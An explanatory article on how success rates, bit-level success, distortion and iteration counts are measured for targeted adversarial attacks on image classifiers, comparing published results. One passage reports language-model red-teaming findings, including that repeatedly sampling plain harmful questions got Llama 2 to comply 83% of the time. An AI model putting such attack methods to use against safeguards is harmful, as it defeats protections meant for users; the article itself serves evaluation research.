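# Metrics for targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers: attack success rate, bit-level success, PSNR and iteration counts

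## Targeted attacks and how classifiers encode labels

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image's pixel values and returns an answer such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named the phenomenon, and many attack algorithms have followed. Researchers compare these algorithms by how often they work, how much they distort the image and how long they run. These measures are hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's goal and how the classifier turns its raw outputs into an answer.

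An attack adds a perturbation δ to an original image x, producing the altered image x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer for x + δ, while a targeted attack, which is harder, succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image amounts to an untargeted attack.

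The size of δ also depends on how targets are chosen. Carlini and Wagner tried random targets, the easiest target for each image and the hardest. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one version of their attack succeeded every time in all three cases against the same network. The average length of δ was 1.94 for the easiest targets, 3.47 for random ones and 6.03 for the hardest, about three times the length for the easiest.

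*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) and *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and Barni, 2024) report results for targeted attacks in unusual detail. Both assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, i.e. how much each output would change if each pixel changed a little, and read the logits, the raw output values before the last step of the network squeezes them into a fixed range such as 0 to 1. Many attacks work on logits because this squeezing shrinks the gradients. For one objective built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth around the original image, compared with one half at the nearest adversarial example.

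### The problem an attacker solves

Szegedy and colleagues wrote the targeted attack as a minimisation problem. In the notation of the JMA paper it reads:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to φ(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), φ gives the classifier's final answer, t is the target and m is the number of pixel values. The first condition requires the attack to reach its target. The second keeps the result a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Real image files hold only 256 levels per pixel value, so an attacker who treats pixels as continuous has to round at the end. Rounding may erase a very small perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner count a success only after rounding.

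Solving the problem exactly is generally too hard. The answer φ jumps from one class to another, which leaves an optimiser no slope to follow. The usual way out is to replace the first condition with a smooth penalty that shrinks as the image gets closer to the target, and to minimise

‖δ‖₂² + λ · penalty(x + δ, t)

If the weight λ is too small, the image hardly changes, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with more distortion than necessary. Many attacks therefore run the whole optimisation several times to find a good λ. When Carlini and Wagner compared penalties, they tried 20 values of λ for each image and ran 10,000 updates for each value. Such searches help explain why running time is an issue.

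### Three ways to encode an answer

A classifier produces a list of n numbers, and a decoding rule turns the list into an answer. Each possible answer has a label vector, the list that the network would ideally produce for it. Each entry of a label vector takes one of two values (0 or 1 in some encodings, −1 or +1 in others), so researchers call the entries bits.

"Bit" has a second meaning in this field. In *bit-flip attacks*, the attacker leaves the images alone and changes bits of the computer memory that stores the network's weights, so there is no image perturbation to measure. Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, flipped 27 of the 88 million weight bits of a ResNet-18 network and made it classify every hen as a goose, while accuracy on other classes stayed at 59.35%. Tondi and colleagues describe some of their tests as a "10-bit flipping attack", but there the ten bits are entries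 of the label vector.

**One-hot encoding** gives each class one bit. With the classes cat, dog and horse, the label vector for cat is (1, 0, 0). Suppose the logits for a photograph are (2.0, 1.0, 0.1). The softmax function converts them to the probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, and the classifier predicts "cat" because it has the highest probability. An attacker who wants "dog" only has to raise the second logit above the other two. Since softmax probabilities add up to 1, raising the target's probability lowers the combined probability of the other classes.

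**Multi-label encoding** is used for classifiers that decide separately whether each of n labels applies. For example, if the outputs for person, car, dog and bicycle are 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 converts them to (1, 0, 1, 0), meaning a person and a dog. Any combination of labels is possible, so there are 2ⁿ possible results, or 16 here. If the target is (1, 1, 0, 0), the number of requested flips, k, is 2. The attacker must raise "car" above 0.5 and lower "dog" below it, while keeping "person" above it and "bicycle" below it.

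Part of the difficulty is keeping the other labels unchanged. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024), in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*, observe that an attack on some labels often changes others, and that adding a penalty to prevent this can push the optimisation in nearly the opposite direction. Song, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, define a targeted attack by one set of labels to change and another to keep, and allow a third set that can take any value. Their example is a spammer who wants an image to be classified as harmless but still as scenery, so that the recommendation system shows it to people who like scenery. Tondi and colleagues are stricter and require the whole label vector to match.

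**Error-correcting output codes** (ECOC) give each class a codeword of −1s and +1s. Take four classes with these codewords:

- A: (+1, +1, +1, +1)
- B: (+1, −1, +1, −1)
- C: (+1, +1, −1, −1)
- D: (+1, −1, −1, +1)

Suppose the network's outputs, squeezed into the range −1 to 1, are (0.9, −0.6, 0.8, −0.7). To decode them, the classifier computes their correlation with each codeword by multiplying each output by the matching codeword entry and adding up the products. The correlations are 0.4 for A, 3.0 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.0 for D, so the classifier predicts B. An attacker who wants C has to make C's correlation the largest of the four, which is possible even if the outputs don't match C's codeword in every bit.

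Codes of this kind entered the adversarial literature as a defence. An attacker can succeed against one-hot encoding by moving a single logit, whereas an ECOC prediction depends on many logits together. According to Zhang and colleagues, Verma and Swami proposed the defence and found that the success rate of an untargeted attack on small photographs fell from 100% to 29%. Zhang and colleagues tested whether that protection would hold against an attack designed for the code.

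In all three encodings, the classifier picks, from a list of permitted label vectors, the one that correlates best with its outputs. One-hot encoding permits n vectors, each with a single 1. Multi-label encoding, when written with −1 and +1 and a threshold of zero, permits all 2ⁿ vectors, so the best match is the sign of each output. ECOC permits a small number of vectors chosen to lie far apart. Because the encodings share this structure, Tondi and colleagues can use one algorithm for all three.

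### The attacks in the published tables

The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the length of δ plus a penalty for the gap between the largest competing logit and the target's logit. The penalty compares two logits at a time, which suits one-hot encoding. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to ECOC by replacing the logits with the correlations. For multi-label classifiers, Song and colleagues gave each label its own penalty, which disappears once that label is safely on the wanted side of its threshold. Their version, listed in tables as ML-C&W or ML-CW, keeps the perturbation that satisfies the most conditions if it cannot satisfy them all.

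Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack, which later tables call the "ECOC attack". They noticed that when a network learns each code bit separately, an attacker can change one bit and leave the rest almost untouched. Their penalty therefore depends only on the bit that is currently furthest from the target codeword. Once that bit improves enough that another is further away, the penalty switches to the other bit.

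LOTS, described in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016), instead alters the image until its values at a chosen layer of the network resemble those of a chosen target. It minimises the Euclidean distance between the two sets of values, with no term to limit the size of δ. Both Siena papers apply LOTS to the logits and build the target from real images of the target class, so LOTS needs such images to exist.

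Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) proposed MLA-LP in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*. The attack treats the loss (the measure of how far the outputs are from the target) as linear for small perturbations, and looks for the smallest δ that brings the loss below a set value. It measures the size of δ by the largest change in any single pixel value, whereas the other attacks keep the Euclidean length small. Mahmood and Elhamifar's attack, which Tondi and colleagues call SemA-ML, changes the chosen labels while keeping the full set of predicted labels consistent in meaning. For instance, it should not switch on "car" and leave "vehicle" off.

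The Jacobian-induced Mahalanobis distance attack (JMA) solves a linearised version of the original problem of Szegedy and colleagues. The Jacobian J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each pixel value. If the network were linear, the shortest perturbation that moves the outputs by d would have squared length dᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d. Tondi and colleagues search for the d that reaches the target's region with the shortest perturbation. This d may not lead to the nearest point of the region, because moving the outputs the same distance takes a much larger perturbation in some directions than in others. In principle one step is enough, but real networks are nonlinear, so the step can miss. When it does, the algorithm moves the image a short way in the same direction and recomputes J. Once it reaches the target, it searches back towards the original image for a smaller perturbation that still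 works.

### The two test set-ups and their metrics

Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 randomly chosen test images from each of three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs, limited to 32 classes). They picked each image's target class at random from the other classes. Their ECOC networks misclassified 2.14% of unaltered images on MNIST, 13.9% on CIFAR-10 and 1.28% on GTSRB. They also ran C&W against ordinary one-hot networks for comparison.

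Tondi and colleagues used 200 images per task, all of which the network had already classified correctly. They repeated the three ECOC tasks, added a one-hot network for traffic signs, and focused mainly on multi-label classifiers. The first version of the paper covers one multi-label dataset, VOC2012, and a later version adds two larger ones.

| Task | Encoding | Bits (n) | Possible answers | Attacked by |
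|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CIFAR-10 | ECOC | 16 | 10 | both papers |
| GTSRB | ECOC | 32 | 32 | both papers |
| VOC2012 | multi-label | 20 | 2²⁰ (about a million) | Tondi and colleagues |
| MS-COCO | multi-label | 80 | 2⁸⁰ | Tondi and colleagues |
| NUS-WIDE | multi-label | 81 | 2⁸¹ | Tondi and colleagues |

For the multi-label tasks, Tondi and colleagues chose targets in two ways. In the easier tests, the target is a label vector that occurs in the training set. Most VOC2012 photographs show only one or a few kinds of object, so these targets differ from the original by only about two bits on average. In the harder tests, they flipped k randomly chosen bits, with k = 5, 10 or 20 (all the bits) on VOC2012 and k = 10 on the larger datasets. Such a target may describe a scene that nobody has photographed. One successful attack with k = 10 removed the car label from the network's output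 and added labels for a person, a cat, a cow, a dog, a sheep, a bicycle, a chair, a potted plant and a monitor. LOTS cannot be used in these tests because there are no example images to imitate. Random flips also break the assumption behind SemA-ML on NUS-WIDE, so Tondi and colleagues compared JMA with SemA-ML separately on that dataset, using targets from the data and targets with every label switched off.

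They set the confidence margin of every attack to zero, so an image counts as a success even if it only just crosses into the target's region. They stopped any attack that had not succeeded on an image within an hour and counted it as a failure.

The results use four metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images for which the classifier gives exactly the target answer. Bit-level success (bASR), which Tondi and colleagues report for multi-label tests, is the average share of bits that match the attacker's target. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel change in decibels, and a higher value means less distortion. The later version of the JMA paper reports the mean squared error (MSE) instead. The iteration count is the number of times the algorithm updated the image. Tondi and colleagues report the average count and the running time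 in seconds, while Zhang and colleagues state only the maximum count they allowed.

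## Attack success rate and how it is counted

Suppose an attacker alters N images and wants the classifier to give the answer tᵢ for image xᵢ. The targeted attack success rate is

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[φ(xᵢ + δᵢ) = tᵢ]

The indicator 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier gives exactly the target answer for the altered image and 0 otherwise, so ASR is the number of successes divided by the number of images. Zhang et al. and Tondi et al. both define it this way. In a multi-label test, an image with 19 of its 20 bits right therefore counts as a failure, just like an image with none right.

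Many papers also require that the perturbation not exceed a set size ε. The tables of Zhang and colleagues and of Tondi and colleagues have no such limit, and Carlini and Wagner count a success "no matter how much change was required". With unlimited distortion, an attacker could turn any photograph into a real photograph of the target class, so a successful δ exists as long as the classifier recognises at least one image of that class. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, therefore treat the failure of an unlimited attack as a sign that the search got stuck. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 72.3% for their attack on MNIST. On the other 27.7% of images the search found nothing within its budget, but a better search might. This argument is weaker for randomly flipped multi-label targets, because the network may not label any image that way.

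### Which images count

Suppose a classifier gets 660 of 1,000 images right, and an attacker targets only those 660 and succeeds on 594. Dividing by 660 gives an ASR of 90%, and dividing by 1,000 gives 59.4%. The first figure is the chance that the attack works on an image the classifier had right. The second is the share of all images that the attack moved from the right class to the target class.

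Tondi and colleagues fine-tuned a network to sort photographs into 2,000 classes, and it reached an accuracy of 66%. Their attack succeeded on 99–100% of the images that this network had classified correctly. As a share of all images, the same result would be about 66%.

A third method keeps every test image in the denominator and counts an image that the classifier already gets wrong as a success with zero distortion. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, uses this method. In the example, it would add 340 successes and bring the rate to 93.4%. This makes sense for untargeted attacks, where any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, an image that is already misclassified is a success only if the wrong answer is the target.

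Researchers have long left out misclassified images. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), which compared attacks with a robustness score called CLEVER, skipped them to avoid making the problem trivial. Carlini and Wagner did the same on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because the network's many mistakes would have made the easiest targets look too easy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used the first 1,000 test images but do not mention excluding misclassified ones.

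Zhang and colleagues don't mention one either. Their CIFAR-10 network has a 13.9% error rate, so a random sample of 300 images would contain about 42 that it misclassified before any attack. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, randomly chosen targets would match about five of them, which would add 1.5 percentage points to the ASR. The same calculation gives less than 0.3 points for MNIST and the traffic signs.

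Tondi and colleagues use only correctly classified images, except on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, where they pick images at random because the network nearly always gets some of the 80 or 81 labels wrong. On these two datasets, the attacker may also have to correct some of the network's mistakes to match the target exactly.

The sample size is not always the one a paper states. Zhang and colleagues say that they attacked 300 images per task, which fits their ECOC results but not their comparison figures for one-hot networks. One of those figures is 25.5%, which would be 76.5 images out of 300. All the one-hot figures are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be with 200 images.

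Some zeros and failures in the tables also reflect computing limits. Carlini and Wagner list JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time, as failing on every ImageNet image, but they could not run it because it would have had to search about 2³⁶ combinations of pixel values at every step. Tondi and colleagues set a time limit of one hour (3,600 seconds). On ECOC traffic signs, the ML-C&W attack took 2,973 seconds per image on average, so some of its failures may be attacks that ran out of time. Their own attack fails in the rare cases where the Jacobian loses full rank, because its formula then has no solution.

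### How the attacker picks the targets

Carlini and Wagner call a random target the average case, the easiest target the best case and the hardest target the worst case, and later papers adapted these choices. To find the easiest and hardest targets, they attack towards every wrong class, except on ImageNet, where they sample 100 classes to save time. An image counts as a best-case success if the attack reaches at least one of these classes, and as a worst-case success only if it reaches all of them.

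For their own attacks, the choice of target affected only the distortion. It had a large effect on the success rate of the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that changes all pixels by the same amount in a single step:

| Dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |

Most of this spread comes from the counting rule. If an attack had a 42% chance of reaching each of nine wrong classes, independently, it would reach at least one of them on 1 − 0.58⁹ = 99.3% of images and all nine on 0.42⁹ = 0.04%. Successes on different targets are not independent for a real image, but these figures are very close to those in the MNIST row. A best-case ASR near 100% is therefore a poor measure of whether an attacker can reach a particular class.

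Trying every target takes a lot of computation, so many papers target only the least likely class, the one to which the classifier gives the lowest probability before the attack. On ImageNet, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong answer counted, 2% when the target was random and 0% when it was the least likely class. A version that takes many small steps succeeded on 100%, 99% and 98%, respectively.

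The effect is also large in recent work on transfer attacks, where the attacker computes the perturbation on one network (the surrogate) and tries it on others. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that aims at the target in many regions of the image at once, and adds it to existing attacks. The table shows success rates with a ResNet-50 surrogate, averaged over the same four victim networks.

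| Attack with the "everywhere" scheme | Ten fixed targets | Random targets | Least likely targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 40.2% | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| Logit | 53.9% | 49.7% | 36.1% |
| CFM | 75.5% | 69.8% | 59.1% |

Zeng and colleagues compared their scheme with a rival method on ten fixed targets. The rival method needs a separately trained network for each target class, so covering all classes would have taken thousands of networks.

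The choice of target also changes how large an improvement looks. Without the new scheme, the Logit attack, which raises the target's logit, had an ASR of 38.6% with random targets and 25.8% with the least likely ones. The scheme added 11.1 and 10.3 percentage points, which are relative gains of 28.8% and 39.9%. Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement as more remarkable for the harder targets. Harder targets do not always lower the ASR. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, the plain Logit attack scored 2.1% for random targets and 3.0% for the least likely ones. At such low rates, the surrogate seems to matter more than the target.

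In *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues re-ran the CFM version of the Everywhere attack and averaged the results over eight fixed target classes. With an Inception-v3 surrogate, 41.2% of the attacks transferred to a VGG-16 network. Zeng and colleagues had reported 25.6% with random targets and the same limit on pixel changes. The two rates are not directly comparable because fixed and random targets are different tasks. The groups may also have used different versions of VGG-16, which could explain part of the gap.

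Zhang et al. and Tondi et al. both use random targets for their single-label tasks. Target difficulty varies much more for multi-label classifiers. On VOC2012, JMA's ASR is 100% for targets that occur in the training set and at best 26% when all 20 bits have to flip.

### What counts as reaching the target

An attack usually counts as successful only if the target is the classifier's top answer, but some tests are looser. Zeng and colleagues also tried their images on Google Cloud Vision, an online service that returns a list of labels for each image, and counted a success if the target, or a class with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list. The best attack succeeded on 47 of 100 images by this standard. This result is not comparable with a top-answer ASR of 47%.

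A stricter criterion requires a confidence margin, so that the attacked image lies well inside the target's region instead of just across the border. Zhang and colleagues tested this because ECOC was supposed to expose adversarial examples through their low confidence. On CIFAR-10, they raised the margin of their own attack from 0 to 5:

| | Margin 0 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 88.0% | 82.7% |
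| PSNR | 38.53 dB | 35.40 dB |
| Average probability of the target class | 0.546 | 0.993 |

With no margin, the network assigned the target class only slightly more than half of the probability on average. With a margin of 5, it assigned the target class a higher probability than the 0.908 it assigned to the original class of clean images. This margin also about doubled the mean squared error and lowered ASR by 5.3 points.

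Zhang and colleagues explain that they left out examples that fell short of the margin, which lowers the ASR, so the lower figure does not mean that fewer images reached the target class. An image that the network assigns to the target with a margin of 4 counts as a success if the required margin is 0 and as a failure if it is 5. The difference between 88.0% and 82.7% is about 16 images out of 300, and some or all of them may still have fooled the network.

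The same test reduced the C&W attack's ASR more, from 62.3% with no margin to 44.6% with a margin of 8 and 42.3% with a margin of 15. However, the two attacks' margins are on different scales, so it would make no sense to compare the attacks at the same margin, such as 5. Zhang and colleagues apply their own attack's margin to the logit of the worst bit, while the adapted C&W attack applies its margin to the gap between two correlations. With the kind of 16-bit codewords they used, that gap cannot exceed 16, so a margin of 15 is close to the maximum.

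### The last iteration, any iteration and restarts

An iterative attack produces a series of images, and several of them may be classified as the target, but many programs check only the last one. Pintor and colleagues use the term "silent success" for an attack that finds an adversarial example along the way but returns a later image that no longer works. They found this fault in the implementations of projected gradient descent, a standard attack, in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). The fault makes the ASR too low and the classifier look more robust than it is. It can be fixed by wrapping the attack in a small piece of code that stores the best image so far.

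The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues checks the image at every update and keeps the smallest successful perturbation. JMA stops once it reaches the target, so it can't move past a success. Both papers therefore count success at any iteration.

Cinà and colleagues also keep the best image from each run in *AttackBench*, but the success rate still depended on the code library. With no limit on distortion, the untargeted attack DeepFool succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images in its Foolbox version and 84.9% in its ART version. An ASR therefore depends on the implementation as well as the algorithm. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends simple checks for faulty code. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and the success rate should never fall when the attacker is allowed more distortion.

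Restarts make success easier in another way. Because a search can get stuck, Carlini and Wagner suggest running it from several random points near the original image. The image then counts as a success if any of the runs works. If one run has probability p of succeeding on a given image and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one success in K runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to compare ASRs when methods get different numbers of attempts. The paper covers red teaming of language models, in which testers try to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the same arithmetic applies to image classifiers. In one published comparison, a new method had an ASR of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt.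 With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

They also tested repetition alone. Asking a version of Llama 2 each plain harmful question 50 times, with a setting that makes its answers more random, gave an ASR of 83%. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised methods against the same model. The two studies used different programs to judge the answers, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new attack that gets K tries should at least beat a simple one given the same number.

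The gain from restarts depends on how the failures are distributed. If an attack succeeds on the same 20% of images in every run, ten restarts leave its success rate at 20%. If it instead has a 20% chance of succeeding on each image in each run, ten restarts raise the rate to 89%. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's answers more random, the single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the ASR over 49 attempts rose because more requests had at least a small chance of working.

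Restarts can weaken an attack if total computation is fixed. Cinà and colleagues found that ART starts the APGD attack five times by default, while the original code starts it once. Under the benchmark's budget, the extra starts used up computation that the attack needed to find smaller perturbations.

It also matters whether the attacker or the researcher chooses the best setting. If an attacker tries ten values of λ on each image and keeps any success, the extra tries are part of the attack. But when a researcher runs ten settings on the whole test set and reports the highest ASR, the result is likely to be slightly too high, because the setting was chosen using those same images. Tondi and colleagues mostly report ML-C&W with the setting that gave it the highest ASR. This favours ML-C&W, which makes JMA's lead over it more convincing.

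### Sampling error

With 200 images, each one is worth half a percentage point, and another random sample would give a somewhat different ASR. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the uncertainty. For an observed rate p̂ on n images it runs between

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Unlike the simpler formula p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), it never goes above 100% and still works when p̂ is close to 0 or 1.

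For 190 successes in 200 the interval is 91.0–97.3%, and for 180 it is 85.1–93.4%. These counts correspond to Tondi and colleagues' results for five random flips on VOC2012, where JMA had an ASR of 95% and ML-C&W about 90%. The intervals overlap, and a test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

However, that test ignores useful information if both attacks are run on the same images with the same targets. Some images are hard for every attack, which adds noise to each ASR without helping to show which attack is better. McNemar's test removes this noise by using only the images on which one attack succeeds and the other fails. If the attacks are equally good, each should be equally likely to be the one that succeeds on such an image.

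JMA's lead of ten images could arise in several ways:

- ML-C&W fails on all ten images that JMA misses and on ten others. All ten disagreements favour JMA, and the p-value is 0.002.
- ML-C&W succeeds on five of the images that JMA misses. The disagreements are then 15 to 5, and the p-value is 0.04.
- The attacks never fail on the same image. The disagreements are 20 to 10, and the p-value is 0.10.

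The two success rates are the same in all three cases, so totals alone cannot show which case applies. A list of the images each attack succeeded on would show this. Publishing it would require no extra experiments, since researchers already need these results to calculate the ASR.

A measured rate of 0% is also uncertain. If the true success rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no success in 200 independent attempts would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. The failure of MLA-LP and SemA-ML on all 200 images in the five-flip test is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Likewise, 200 successes out of 200 are consistent with a true rate as low as 98.5%. With 300 images, the margin is 1%.

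These calculations cover only the choice of images, not the effects of retraining the network or using another implementation of the attack.

### Comparing rates from different papers

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the number an experiment produces from the quantity it is meant to estimate. They argue that two ASRs are comparable if the underlying quantities are comparable and each experiment measures its own accurately. The first condition fails when the ASRs use different denominators, targets, margins or numbers of tries. A larger sample does not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

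The second condition is a serious problem for language models, where a person or another program has to judge whether an answer is harmful. In one of their examples, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet the expected ASRs are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. Image classifiers mostly avoid this problem, since the output shows whether the attack worked. Two exceptions are silent successes and the matching of similar labels on Google Cloud Vision.

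Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, similarly conclude that comparisons of attacks on image classifiers across papers are unreliable because of inconsistent models and metrics, unchecked re-implementations and unequal computing budgets.

The two main papers in this area allow a direct check, because Tondi and colleagues repeated the attacks of Zhang and colleagues on the same three datasets with the same parameters. These are the results against ECOC networks at the most generous setting, with up to 2,000 updates for each of ten values of λ:

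| Dataset | ECOC attack, Zhang and colleagues | ECOC attack, Tondi and colleagues | C&W, Zhang and colleagues | C&W, Tondi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 93% | 42.3% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 99% | 92.6% | 99% |
| MNIST | 72.3% | 73% | 57.6% | 52% |

The results for the ECOC attack agree to within one point, but those for C&W differ by 6 to 11 points, and not always in the same direction. The C&W gap could be chance on MNIST, but it is too large for that on the other two datasets. Tondi and colleagues left out misclassified images, which might explain a point or two on CIFAR-10. The networks also seem to differ, since Zhang and colleagues describe a separate branch for each of the 16 code bits on CIFAR-10, while Tondi and colleagues report ten branches.

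Whatever its cause, the discrepancy between the two papers changes how the attacks compare on CIFAR-10. In the 2020 results the ECOC attack beats C&W by six points, and in the later ones the two are level. Someone who took the ECOC attack's 98.6% from the first paper and C&W's 99% from the second would conclude that C&W was slightly better. The traffic signs are the only case where the ECOC attack's lead, more than 50 points in both papers, is too large for these differences in counting to reverse.

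## Bit-level success in classifiers that assign several labels

ASR gives no credit for near misses, so Tondi and colleagues also report bit-level success for their multi-label tests. As a formula, it is

bASR = (1/Nn) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[φⱼ(xᵢ + δᵢ) = tᵢⱼ]

Here N is the number of images, n is the number of bits per image, φⱼ is the j-th bit of the classifier's answer and tᵢⱼ is the j-th bit of the target for image i. An image counts towards ASR only if all n of its bits match. This definition of bASR includes the bits that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Tondi and colleagues' wording suggests a narrower count, but their numbers do not fit that reading.

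### How wrong bits are spread over the images

Suppose an attacker targets 10 images with 20 labels each, and 20 of the 200 bits end up wrong. The bASR is 90%. If two images have ten wrong bits each, the other eight are complete successes and the ASR is 80%. If every image has two wrong bits, the ASR is 0%.

In general, the average number of wrong bits per image is n(1 − bASR), with both rates written as fractions. Every failed image has at least one wrong bit and at most n, so this average must lie between 1 − ASR and n(1 − ASR). Rearranging gives

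1 − n(1 − bASR) ≤ ASR ≤ bASR

The lower limit on ASR is often useless. With 20 labels, it is above zero only if bASR exceeds 95%, and with 80 labels, only if bASR exceeds 98.75%. A bASR of 94% on 20 labels is compatible with any ASR from 0% to 94%.

The two rates together also show how badly the failures missed:

wrong bits per failed image = n(1 − bASR) / (1 − ASR)

In the example, this is ten bits in the first case and two in the second. Tondi and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50 network include a real case like this. With VOC2012 targets taken from the training set, LOTS had a bASR of 96.1% and an ASR of 83%, while MLA-LP had a bASR of 95.0% and an ASR of 22%. MLA-LP failed much more often, but its failed images had only about 1.3 wrong bits on average, compared with 4.6 for LOTS.

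ASR and bASR can move in opposite directions. On MS-COCO, Tondi and colleagues ran ML-C&W against a small classifier built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text. Changing the starting weight and the iteration limit raised bASR from 93.7% to 94.8% but lowered ASR from 21% to 11%. Choosing the setting with the higher bASR would therefore have nearly halved the number of complete successes.

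The limits also provide a quick check on published tables. In one of the ten-flip tests on VOC2012, JMA has an ASR of 1.00 and a bASR of 0.9975. Complete success on every image would make bASR exactly 1, but rounding can explain the difference. If one image out of 200 failed with all ten requested bits still wrong, bASR would be 0.9975 and ASR would be 0.995, which rounds to 1.00.

### Whether the errors cluster

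If every bit had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, ASR would equal bASRⁿ. If the bits were independent but differed in difficulty, ASR would be the product of their n success rates, which is never larger than bASRⁿ. An ASR well above bASRⁿ therefore means that the errors cluster on certain images.

| Attack on VOC2012 | Requested flips | bASR | bASR²⁰ | Reported ASR | Wrong bits per failed image |
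|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTS | about 2.1 | 97.87% | 65% | 66% | 1.3 |
| MLA-LP | about 2.1 | 95.60% | 41% | 58% | 2.1 |
| JMA | 10 | 98.05% | 67% | 88% | 3.3 |
| ML-C&W | 10 | 95.57% | 40% | 72% | 3.2 |
| JMA | 20 | 67.95% | 0.04% | 26% | 8.7 |

The ASR of LOTS is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. This doesn't prove that its errors are independent, because clustering raises the ASR and unequal difficulty lowers it, and the two effects can cancel. Most failures were near misses, since failed images averaged 1.25 wrong bits, which means at least about three quarters of them had only one.

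Tondi and colleagues suggest that these misses occur because LOTS builds its target by averaging the logits of real images that have the wanted labels, and such images can look very different. For example, images of a crowded street and a football match can both have the label "person", but the average of their logits may not correspond to any plausible image.

JMA's bit errors at ten flips cluster in certain images, since its ASR is 21 points higher than it would be if the errors were independent. Some combinations of image and target are probably much harder than others, so the attack either sets every bit correctly or leaves several wrong. Correcting one more bit per failed image would therefore make many failed LOTS attacks succeed, but few failed JMA attacks.

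### What an unchanged image scores

If the attacker asks for k flips and the classifier labelled the original image correctly, n − k of the n bits match the target before the attack starts, so the unchanged image has a bASR of 1 − k/n. With 20 labels, this baseline is 95% for one flip, 75% for five, 50% for ten and 0% for 20. A bASR of 75% is therefore no improvement over the baseline for five flips, but a large one for 20.

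Tondi and colleagues seem to count every bit that matches the target when they compute bASR, including bits the attack was not asked to flip. They describe bASR as the average percentage of bits "successfully modified by the attack", which, taken literally, would count only the requested flips and give an unchanged image 0%. But SemA-ML, the attack that tries to keep labels consistent in meaning, had a bASR of 74.12% at five flips and 49.94% at ten in the random-flip tests on VOC2012, although it never reached the target. If all matching bits count, an unchanged image would score 75% and 50%. On three other networks, SemA-ML's bASR at ten flips was 49.80%, 49.95% and 49.70%.

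Read literally, the bASR figures mean that SemA-ML made three quarters of the requested flips in one test and half of them on four different networks, without one complete success. It is far more likely that bASR measures agreement over all bits and that SemA-ML changed almost nothing. This is an inference from the numbers, and the code that Tondi and colleagues published could confirm it. At 20 flips the two readings give the same result, because the attacker wants to change every bit.

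The baseline can be removed by rescaling:

corrected score = (bASR − baseline) / (k/n)

Suppose an attack makes h of the k requested flips and wrongly flips d of the other n − k bits. The number of matching bits changes from n − k to n − k + h − d, so the corrected score is (h − d)/k. The score is 100% for complete success and 0% for an unchanged image. It is negative if the attack makes more wrong flips than requested ones, and can fall as low as −(n − k)/k.

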